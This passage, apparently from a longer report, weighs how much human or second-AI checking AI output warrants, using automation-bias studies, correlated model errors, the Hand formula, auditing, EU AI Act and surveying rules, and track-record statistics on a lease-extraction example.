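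Time pressure seems to have little effect on how often people follow wrong AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants with 30 seconds per question followed wrong chatbot advice about as often (72%) as those with no time limit (75%), though they answered fewer questions correctly, with or without the chatbot. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Time pressure did not change how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. Giving reviewers more time may therefore help them reason better without making them less willing to defer to the AI.

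Expertise helps, though not always. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point doing an identification task abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one less than half as often as the general public (3.9% against 9.0%). But among the Greek teachers, those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology deferred most to a harsh AI mark. These differences were uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that the most enthusiastic user of a tool is its best reviewer. Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

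Some experts make the opposite mistake and resist good advice. In an experiment described by Gies College of Business (2026), auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, then worked through an audit case that included information from an AI system. The researchers reported in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that experienced auditors who lacked digital skills newly in demand reacted defensively to AI-supported advice. An auditor who rejects advice for this reason, like one who accepts it unread, has not checked it.

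*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which surveys earlier research before testing AI systems that look for security flaws, reports that reviewers can reduce over-reliance by reaching their own judgement before they see the AI's. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who made their own estimates first, moved to the AI's side of a key threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The AI was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38, so its wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. That figure can't be compared directly with the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's study, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist.

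In the lease example, a reviewer would have to find the rent in the lease and write it down before looking at the table. This takes longer than comparing the entry with a highlighted passage, but it gives the reviewer an independent figure to compare with the system's.

### Aids with weak or mixed results

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that an AI system's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make verifying the output easier than doing the task alone. A link to the clause that states the rent should meet this condition. If the system reports that a lease has no termination right, a paragraph explaining why does not meet it, because the reviewer would still have to read the whole lease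 to check.

Paying people for accuracy has had little effect on how many AI errors they catch. Beck and colleagues offered some people a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%, but accuracy did not improve. The bonus may have been too small, or people may not have known enough to check the hard tables. Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after each question whether they were right. Together, these reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers but did not eliminate it.

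Warnings look more promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had information about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who did not. But noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than finding each one. The doctors in Pakistan had also received 20 hours of training rather than a brief warning.

The design of the review form can also affect how many errors people catch. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in the correct figure after marking one as wrong, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A lease team that wants to find as many errors as possible could let reviewers flag an entry with one click and have someone else correct it.

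### Checking by a second AI

Because people review slowly and tend to defer to the AI, a team might have a second AI system check the first one's work. As with human review, the value of this check depends on whether it catches the first system's errors that other checks miss.

AI systems often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some agreement is natural because one wrong option usually looks more plausible than the others, but it still means a second model will often approve the first one's mistake. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes without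 becoming better at catching each other's.

Studies from 2026 have found the same pattern in other tasks:

- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which.
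- **Fact-checking.** In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, both misjudged 124 claims. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.
- **Grading.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected the errors that one grading model had made most confidently. Other AI systems repeated the wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were unrelated.

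A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). If the two models' misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96.

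The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The 56.7% is also the best result from several possible pairings of the reviews, and the worst was 44.7%. Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matching by hand. Newer models may find more, but both reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors.

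The reviewers, Claude and the three outside models, were also poor at finding omissions. They found 14% to 21% of the planted omissions, compared with 35% to 58% of the factual errors. A second AI therefore has much the same weakness as a human reviewer who reads only the output.

The information available to the second system matters as much as the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of an AI judge that flagged a faulty answer once it could also see the three passages on which the answer was based. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a test using several short programs, each with one planted bug. Some bugs broke an industry convention that the code did not reveal, such as how insurers divide a yearly premium into days. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending partly on how easily they could infer the rule from the code.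 Using models from several families did not remove the problem. A lease checker likewise needs both the leases and a written definition of each column.

Whether a second AI counts as independent verification depends on how the team uses it. If it is given only the table and reports that the rents look plausible, it has checked nothing against an outside source. If it extracts the terms from the leases without access to the table, the comparison rests on an independent source, but the second system may misread the leases in the same way as the first. If it repeats the first system's mistake in 60 of the 100 wrong entries, the two tables will agree on those 60, and nobody will have a reason to check them against the leases. Before counting the comparison as verification, the team should test both systems on leases whose terms it already knows and measure how often they make the same mistake.

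A second AI is most useful for work that people would otherwise skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code and found faults in it, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. Another thought the AI seemed right but could not be certain without reading all the code, and some used Claude to check the AI's criticism. Somebody still has to check the important findings against the code.

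### The objection that human review is a formality

If reviewers accept most wrong answers, requiring a human to review AI output may only provide someone to blame. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), seems to support this view. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access evidently failed to use much of the model's good advice, so their involvement may have made the results worse in that trial.

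The objection holds for some kinds of review, but it generalises too much from artificial tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their normal work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The mammography experiment is an important exception, because the radiologists were doing a familiar task and still deferred to the AI.

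Review works well when the reviewer can quickly compare a specific claim with a reliable source instead of judging whether the output sounds right. Looking up a citation is the simplest example. Checking a rent against the clause that states it is nearly as reliable, and the online workers caught about four-fifths of such errors without any legal training.

Reading only the output and looking for something odd is close to a formality, because it will miss most omissions and many errors that depend on a definition or on a judgement about the whole document. To check whether an AI's table of lease terms has left out any termination rights, someone has to read the leases before seeing the table, so that they can't defer to it, list the rights they find, and then compare the two lists.

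If the team cannot do this for all 10,000 leases, it can use a random sample. Suppose readers find 50 termination rights in 500 leases and the table contains only 45 of them. The system has missed about one in ten, so the rest of the table probably lacks many more, even if every entry matches its highlighted passage. Human readers miss clauses too, so the team should also look at rights that appear in the table but not on the readers' list to see how much the readers overlooked.

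## How the stakes change the amount of checking owed

A reader who lists a lease's termination rights before looking at the AI system's table will find more errors than one who skims the table, but will take longer. Whether the team owes investors this extra work depends partly on how much a missed error would cost.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known rule for weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents. In January 1944, a tug's crew threw off a line between two rows of barges in New York Harbor, and six barges broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

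The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

These quantities change with the circumstances. The danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. The burden includes more than money, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. This bargee had made up his excuse, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and thought custom might decide that.

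Hand thought the bargee could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, because the men who checked the mooring lines would have ignored him. But the bargee would have found the hole and called for help. Similarly, a reviewer can't stop an AI system from misreading a lease, but can find the mistake before investors rely on it.

### When one more check is worth its cost

Hand's formula needs a small change to fit checking, because a check prevents only the losses from errors it finds. Let c be the cost of one check, p the error rate, d the detection rate and L the loss from an uncaught error. The check is worth making if

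c < p × d × L

The right-hand side is the average loss that one check prevents. In the lease example, c is $20 and d is 80%:

| Error rate | Loss per missed error | Value of a check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $40 | Yes |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $20 | Break-even |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | $8 | No |
| 0.2% | $50,000 | $80 | Yes |
| 0.05% | $50,000 | $20 | Break-even |

At an error rate of 1%, the team should check every lease, because the check costs $200,000 and catches 80 errors that would have cost $400,000 in total. At 0.2%, the same check catches only 16 errors, which would have cost $80,000, so it costs more than it saves.

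The break-even error rate, at which a check is worth what it costs, is c ÷ (d × L). For the lease team, it is 0.5%. If each missed error costs $50,000, it falls to 0.05%, or one wrong entry in 2,000. The team therefore only needs to know whether its actual error rate is above or below the break-even rate, which a track record can often show.

A check that catches fewer errors breaks even at a higher error rate. In the experiment with emissions figures, reviewers caught only 31% of the errors that broke the task's definitions. At that detection rate, a $20 check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3%. These errors do as much damage as others, so the team should look for a better way to find them, such as giving reviewers a written definition of each column.

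The team can also use the formula to decide when to stop checking. If the error rate starts at 1%, a first check reduces it to 0.2%, so a second check of the same kind is worth at most $8 and the team can skip it. With $50,000 at stake per error, the second check is worth up to $80 and a third up to $16. These are upper limits because errors that survive one check tend to be harder for the next to find.

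If every lease had the same figures, the team should check either all of them or none, apart from a sample to measure the error rate. But leases differ in how much a mistake would cost and how likely one is. At an error rate of 0.2%, a lease is worth checking if a mistake in it would cost more than $12,500, so the team might check only the leases of its largest tenants. Some entries are also more likely to be wrong. If one in five entries with a strangely high rent is a mistake, checking such an entry is worth $800. This is one explanation for why the law makes people follow up red flags even when it lets them rely on everything else.

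*Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's formula to the design of AI systems and counts human oversight as part of the burden B. It suggests that a system's own risk estimates could supply P and L, and that claimants could obtain them as evidence. A team that ignored a system's warning that an entry was probably wrong would have little defence. But high reported confidence would not justify skipping a check, since AI systems can report high confidence in wrong answers.

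### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose its contracts limit its liability, so that a missed error costs the team $500 and investors the other $4,500. If the team counts only its own share, a check at the 1% error rate is worth $4, and the team skips it. The prudent-person standard in Section 11 prevents this by making the team count investors' losses as its own.

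The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but AI systems often repeat a mistake. Suppose 3,000 of the leases use the same standard form, and there is a 1% chance that the system misreads that form's termination clause every time. The expected number of errors is the same as if each lease had its own 1% chance, but the investors will probably lose either nothing or $15 million, and the larger loss could make the bonds default. Checking the first of these leases is worth about $120,000, because finding the mistake once reveals it in all 3,000. After the team has carefully read a few, further checks for this mistake are worth very little, so the team should check some leases of every standard form before it checks many of any one form.

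Some losses are also irreversible. A company can correct an overstated rent and compensate an investor, but a hospital cannot undo the brain damage caused by giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a bleed. In such cases, any dollar figure for L is partly a guess about something money can't replace. Even for purely financial losses, an average can mislead. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the first could bankrupt a small firm.

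More checking is not always more careful, because checking takes time and the delay can harm the person the check is meant to protect. A stroke drug helps patients less the longer they wait for it, so a decision about whether to get a second reading of a scan should account for the harm from waiting as well as the radiologist's pay.

Finally, the formula assumes that someone will use the AI system, so it leaves out what people lose if heavy checking requirements make them give it up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that typing the lease table by hand costs $60 a lease and produces errors in 2% of entries, while the AI system costs $1 a lease and makes errors in 1%. Including the losses from errors, typing costs $160 a lease, the unchecked system $51, and the system with one check $31. The team should check, but if it typed the table by hand because it could not afford the checks, it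 would lose $109 more a lease than if it used the system unchecked.

### Objections to pricing care

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) sets out the economic theory behind this use of the formula. In this theory, a precaution is reasonable if it is rational, meaning that it costs less than the injury it can be expected to prevent. Someone would be foolish to give up an activity that brings them $100 and an expected injury of $90. Economists apply the same test when one person gets the $100 and another suffers the injury.

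Many philosophers object to that last step, because people may take risks with their own welfare that they are not entitled to take with someone else's. At an error rate of 0.2%, the lease team saves $200,000 by checking nothing, and investors lose $80,000 that the checks would have saved. The total cost is lower, but an investor can still ask why they should lose money so that the team can save it.

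One answer is to make the team compensate investors. The encyclopedia points out that strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, gives them the same incentive to take precautions as a negligence rule. The team would still skip the checks, because paying $100,000 for all 20 errors is cheaper than spending $200,000 on checks and then $20,000 on the four errors they miss, but the investors would get their money back. How much checking is worthwhile is therefore a separate question from who should pay for the remaining errors. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the legal scholar George Fletcher's moral reason for such payments, which is that people who impose risks on others that those others do not impose on them must compensate for the harm. On this view, the lease team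 would owe bond investors compensation because the investors put it at no comparable risk.

Compensation is a poor remedy for death or serious injury. The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that businesses whose activities could kill or seriously injure people should spend more on precautions than cost-benefit analysis would justify. The formula can include this by multiplying the loss by a weight w, so that a check is worth making if c < w × p × d × L. If w is 3, a check previously worth $8 is worth $24 and passes the test. Keating's theory does not supply a number for w, but choosing one openly at least lets other people dispute it.

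According to the encyclopedia, Keating still balances safety against cost, and the same reasoning would oblige strangers to rescue people from dangers they did not create, which tort law generally does not require. This is a serious problem for a theory of all tort law, but it matters less for a doctor or underwriter, who already has a duty to the patient or investor and only needs to know how much care that duty requires.

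Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman reject the economic approach more thoroughly. They argue that a negligence case is about whether the defendant wronged this particular claimant, and that a theory about minimising society's costs cannot explain why this defendant must pay this claimant. Economists reply that private lawsuits are a practical way to enforce efficient rules, because people with money at stake have a reason to sue. Weinrib and Coleman better explain why courts link the two parties, but courts must still decide how much care the defendant owed the claimant, and the chance and size of the harm are relevant to that.

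Others object that any finite value placed on safety is too low. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a speed limit of 5 miles per hour, which would make the roads safer but do too much harm in other ways, including delayed emergency services and spoiled food. Even if a hospital with ten radiologists refuses to set a value on safety, it still has to decide which scans to have two of them read.

The formula is less exact as a legal test than it looks. Hand put no numbers into it, and he accepted that custom might settle part of the question. A team that printed the unchecked lease table because $8 is less than $20 would also have to prove in a Section 11 case that its investigation was reasonable, and would need good evidence for the 0.2% figure. The formula is more useful for showing which facts a team should find out than for proving that it owed no checking.

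### Auditors and the specialists they hire

Some professional rules already vary the amount of checking in roughly this way, without using a formula. One is *AS 1210*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. It covers auditors who hire a specialist from another field, such as an appraiser to value a client's buildings. Auditors face much the same difficulty with specialists as users do with AI. CFO Dive quotes the PCAOB as saying that a specialist's work is highly technical and "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor".

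Under AS 1210, how closely the auditor must review the specialist's work depends on:

- how significant the work is to the auditor's conclusion
- the risk of a material misstatement in the matter concerned
- the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability

The first two resemble L and p in the formula, and the third also affects p, because a skilled appraiser makes fewer mistakes. If the buildings are nearly all of the client's assets, the auditor must review the valuation more closely than if they are a small part. The auditor can't use a specialist who lacks the necessary skill, however thorough the review. This is sensible because reviews miss some errors, and the worse the original work, the more errors remain.

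The auditor must also consider the specialist's objectivity, and needs more evidence when the specialist is less objective. If an appraiser has a business relationship with the client that affects the appraiser's objectivity, the auditor must do extra work on the data, assumptions and methods, or hire someone else. With an AI system, the conflict of interest might lie with the person who chose the system and wrote its instructions, who might own shares in the landlord. A lease table that the landlord's staff produced therefore deserves more checking than one the underwriters produced with the same system.

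AS 1210 does not cover AI systems, because it defines a specialist as "a person (or firm)". Under the standard, auditors ordinarily have to do more work if a specialist's report contains disclaimers that affect their use of it, or if its findings conflict with other evidence. Many AI vendors disclaim the accuracy of everything their systems produce, so an auditor who treated such a disclaimer like an appraiser's could hardly ever accept AI output without further checks.

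### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The Act's main rule on human oversight requires it to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, much as Hand did (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*).

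Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less if both people tend to misjudge the same faces.

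The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the EU's product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities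 must comply by August 2030.

The Act varies oversight with risk, but Article 14 does not set a detection rate that overseers must reach. The trial of trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias is not enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An overseer who has the right training and a stop button but approves every output could pass a checklist. The test could reasonably vary with the stakes too. An experiment with planted errors might cost too much for a school with one marking tool, but not for a company that screens a million job applicants.

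### The surveyors' standard

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body whose members value, measure and inspect property, has made more specific rules. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound RICS members worldwide since 9 March 2026. It covers AI output with a "material impact" on a surveyor's service, such as a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on in a report, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The impact of such a recommendation is easy to underestimate, because a surveyor who looks only where the system recommends will never see the faults it missed.

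The surveyor must decide whether such output is reliable enough for its purpose and record the decision in writing. The record must state any relevant assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, and whether anything could reduce those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor concludes that the output is not fit for its purpose, the client must be told in writing.

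For automated or high-volume work, such as the 10,000 leases, the standard treats a written decision about each output as generally "neither necessary nor proportionate". The firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those it did not sample. Firms must also keep a register of the likelihood and impact of each AI risk, and review it at least quarterly.

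The standard does not specify how large or frequent the samples should be, or what error rate is too high. The break-even rate could serve as the limit on errors. A firm whose samples suggested an error rate of 1% in the lease table would know to check every lease, since its break-even rate is 0.5%. Without such a limit, a firm could sample regularly, find the same errors each time, and never decide that there were too many. The gap could also matter in court, because RICS expects judges to take its standards into account.

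### The same summary in a note and a prospectus

Under all these rules, the amount of checking depends largely on how people use an output. RICS judges material impact by "the facts and circumstances of output use", and one factor under AS 1210 is how much the auditor's conclusion depends on the specialist's work. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes the same point about the AI Act. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions differs from a system that ranks job applicants, and saying "it is just a chatbot" does not settle whether a system is high-risk.

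Suppose an AI system summarises a lease, with a 1% chance of an error and an 80% chance that a check would find it. If a property manager wants the summary as a private note before phoning the tenant, an error might cost $50, since the tenant will probably correct it, and a check is worth 40 cents. If the same summary goes into the prospectus, where an error costs $5,000, the check is worth $40. If the landlord uses it to decide whether to evict the tenant, and a wrongful eviction would cost $50,000, the check is worth $400.

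The choice of tool still matters, because it affects the other parts of the formula. A more accurate system lowers p, and one that links each answer to the right clause can make a check easier and more likely to succeed. But the tool alone doesn't determine how much checking is owed, so a firm's list of approved AI systems is incomplete unless it also records what each system is approved for.

Output also tends to move from one use to another. The manager might reasonably leave the private note unchecked, but a colleague could find it in the file six months later and paste it into a draft prospectus. Unless the colleague asks how the lease summary was produced, neither person may see a need to check it. The colleague owes the check because they raised the stakes. The manager could make this much easier by writing at the top of the note that an AI system produced it and nobody has compared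 it with the lease.

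## How a track record changes the amount of checking owed

A track record is the measured past error rate of one version of a system on one kind of task. If the lease system's record showed its error rate was below the break-even rate of 0.5%, the team could stop checking every lease, because further checks would cost more than they saved. But a run of correct entries is weaker evidence of a low error rate than people tend to assume.

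### What a clean run proves

Suppose the team checks the table against 300 leases picked at random and finds no errors. Even if its readers notice every error, the error rate may still be above zero, since a system that gets one lease in 500 wrong will get 300 in a row right more than half the time.

If the error rate is p, and an error in one lease makes an error in another no more likely, the chance of finding no errors in n leases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible error rate, statisticians usually look for the rate at which this much luck would occur only 5% of the time:

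(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 leases without an error, the team can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 leases without an error would happen at most about one time in 20.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 such operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 5%. The same reasoning gives the 7% limit for the 41 correct answers in the first test of LEXI, the German document-review tool.

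The rule overstates the evidence when errors come in groups. If the 300 leases use only ten standard forms, and the system misreads a form in the same way every time, the team has tested only ten forms. A system that misreads a quarter of all forms could still read those ten correctly.

### The average estimate and the cautious bound

The 1% figure is an upper limit. If the team prefers a best estimate, it can use Bayesian statistics. This method combines a prior (how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test) with the test results to give a posterior (how likely each rate seems afterwards). If the prior is uniform, meaning that every error rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely, the average of the posterior after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.33% for 300 leases.

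The team could stop checking every lease if it relied on the average estimate, which is below the break-even rate of 0.5%, but it would have to continue if it relied on the cautious bound of 1%.

If the team only wants to minimise expected loss, it should use the average estimate of the error rate, because expected loss rises in proportion to that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that a cautious bound can backfire by making a different risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, which implies a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. The researchers' prior, which drew on medical experts'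 advice, gave an average false-positive rate of 0.007% and a 5.3% chance that she had it.

The lease team could make a similar mistake. After 100 clean leases, the upper bound on the system's error rate is 3% and the average estimate is about 1%. If people who type the table by hand get 2% of entries wrong, a team that used the upper bound would keep typing, even though the system is probably more accurate.

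But the average depends on the prior, which people can disagree about. Winkler and colleagues object that a uniform prior gives even odds that the error rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. Another standard prior halves the estimate for the 300 leases to 0.17%. Data from an earlier system can change the estimate even more. Suppose an older system got two of 100 leases wrong, and the team considers those results as good evidence about the new system as its own results. After 300 clean leases, the average is two in 400, which is exactly the break-even rate.

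A team that may have to prove its diligence in court should use the bound, because an opponent cannot attack it by proposing a different prior. The bound also suits decisions in which other people bear most of the loss. In the lease example, the extra caution adds little burden.

### Why high stakes can put relief out of reach

If its checks caught every error, the team would need 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 clean checks to lower the bound to 0.5%. But they catch only 80% of errors, so some leases that seemed clean will be wrong. At an error rate of p, the chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − 0.8p)^n, which raises the requirement to 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750 clean checks.

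The general formula is simple. With c as the cost of a check, d as the detection rate and L as the loss from a missed error, the break-even rate is c ÷ (d × L). The team needs 3 ÷ (d × break-even rate) clean checks, which simplifies to

n = 3L/c

The detection rate cancels out, because a weaker check provides less evidence but the team also loses less by dropping it. Since each check costs c, building the whole record costs 3L, or three times the loss from one missed error. If the team instead uses the average estimate with a uniform prior, it needs about a third as many checks.

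| Loss per missed error | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed, average estimate | Clean checks needed, cautious bound | Cost of meeting the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.5% | about 250 | about 750 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | about 2,500 | about 7,500 | $150,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.005% | about 25,000 | about 75,000 | $1.5 million |

If each error costs $5,000, using the bound costs $10,000 more than using the average, which is little compared with the $200,000 it costs to check every lease. At $50,000 an error, the team has to check three-quarters of its leases before it can reduce its checking. At $500,000, it doesn't have enough leases to reach that point.

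A good system may also fail the test. Suppose the break-even rate is 0.05% and the system's true error rate is 0.02%. The team would find at least one error in 7,500 checks about 70% of the time. With one error in the record, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need nearly 12,000 checks, but it has only 10,000 leases.

The numbers are even less practical in medicine. A hospital that valued the harm from a missed brain bleed at $5 million and paid $100 for a second reading would need 150,000 scans without a missed bleed before it could justify dropping the second reading. The vendor would probably replace the system before one hospital had read that many. Thirty hospitals using the same version could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, if their scanners and patients were similar enough for one record to apply to all of them.

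### Other tasks and easier documents

An AI system's record on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another, even when the documents look alike. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six financial paperwork tasks. All four extracted fixed fields, such as a fund's fees, almost perfectly, but their accuracy on reconciliation averaged only about 80%. Reconciliation meant working out whether an account's closing balance followed from its opening balance and a list of transactions and, if not, how large the discrepancy was. One model was right 92.7% of the time across all six tasks but only 31.9% of the time on reconciliation.

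The study is small, and most of its documents were computer-generated and cleaner than real ones, so accuracy in practice may well be lower. Still, a gap this large is a strong reason to keep a separate track record for each task. A system that copies rents from leases perfectly could be poor at calculating what a tenant owes after three rent reviews.

Easy past cases have the same effect. Suppose the team's 600 clean checks covered 570 modern typed leases and 30 old ones with handwritten amendments. Together they give a bound of 0.5%, but the old leases alone give a bound of nearly 10%. If the next batch is mostly old leases, the team has almost no useful record. Nomura's samples failed for a related reason, since they did not represent the loans it sold.

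A single success in a demonstration is even weaker evidence of reliability. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up got at least one case entirely right in a single run. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across all cases and repeated runs. When models compared several real documents, repeated runs agreed exactly on only 53% of items, so a correct answer in one run did not guarantee the same answer in the next.

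### New versions

Vendors replace their models often, and a newer version can be worse at a particular job. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of several models the same sets of instructions for grading how well a passage answered a search query. With one set, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A team using these models therefore cannot assume an upgrade will help, even if the new version scores better on the vendor's tests.

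A new version with a better average can also make mistakes the old one didn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items the older version had graded correctly. Grading search results involves more judgement than copying a rent, so the rates for lease extraction may be quite different.

Researchers call such a loss a negative flip. If a team could predict which entries would flip, it could recheck only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined easily computed warning signs, such as the model's confidence and how far its output had shifted between versions, and found none that worked universally. Without one, the team would have to test the new version on a random sample.

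A team may not know that the model it relies on has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model without changing the address that customers' software uses to reach it. The team can reduce this risk by choosing a service that lets it stay on one version, or by regularly rerunning the system on leases whose terms it already knows.

### Failures the record leaves out

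A misspelt street name and a missing termination right count equally in an error rate. Suppose 0.3% of entries contain a mistake that costs $100, and 0.01% contain one that costs $5 million. The expected loss per lease is 30 cents from the common mistake and $500 from the rare one. Yet a team that carefully read 600 leases would have only about a 6% chance of finding the rare mistake. The team should keep a separate record for errors that could do serious damage, and use the loss from those errors to decide how long that record must be.

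If the landlord has used a lease table for five years without a complaint, that is weaker evidence of the table's accuracy than 10,000 clean checks. Tenants complain when the landlord charges too much but have little reason to when it charges too little, and an overlooked termination right may cause no trouble until a tenant uses it.

The answers used to score a test can be wrong too. Ahuja found that one answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and the error was noticed only because a result looked implausible. Lease readers who see the system's entries before reading the lease could produce a similarly faulty key.

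### A drug dog's record in the Supreme Court

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered what sort of record justifies relying on a drug-detection dog. According to the opinion on FindLaw, sheriff's officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in 2006. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled again, and the search found nothing of interest.

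An officer may search a vehicle with probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Florida's highest court held that the state could not establish probable cause without full records of the dog's performance on patrol. Officer Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

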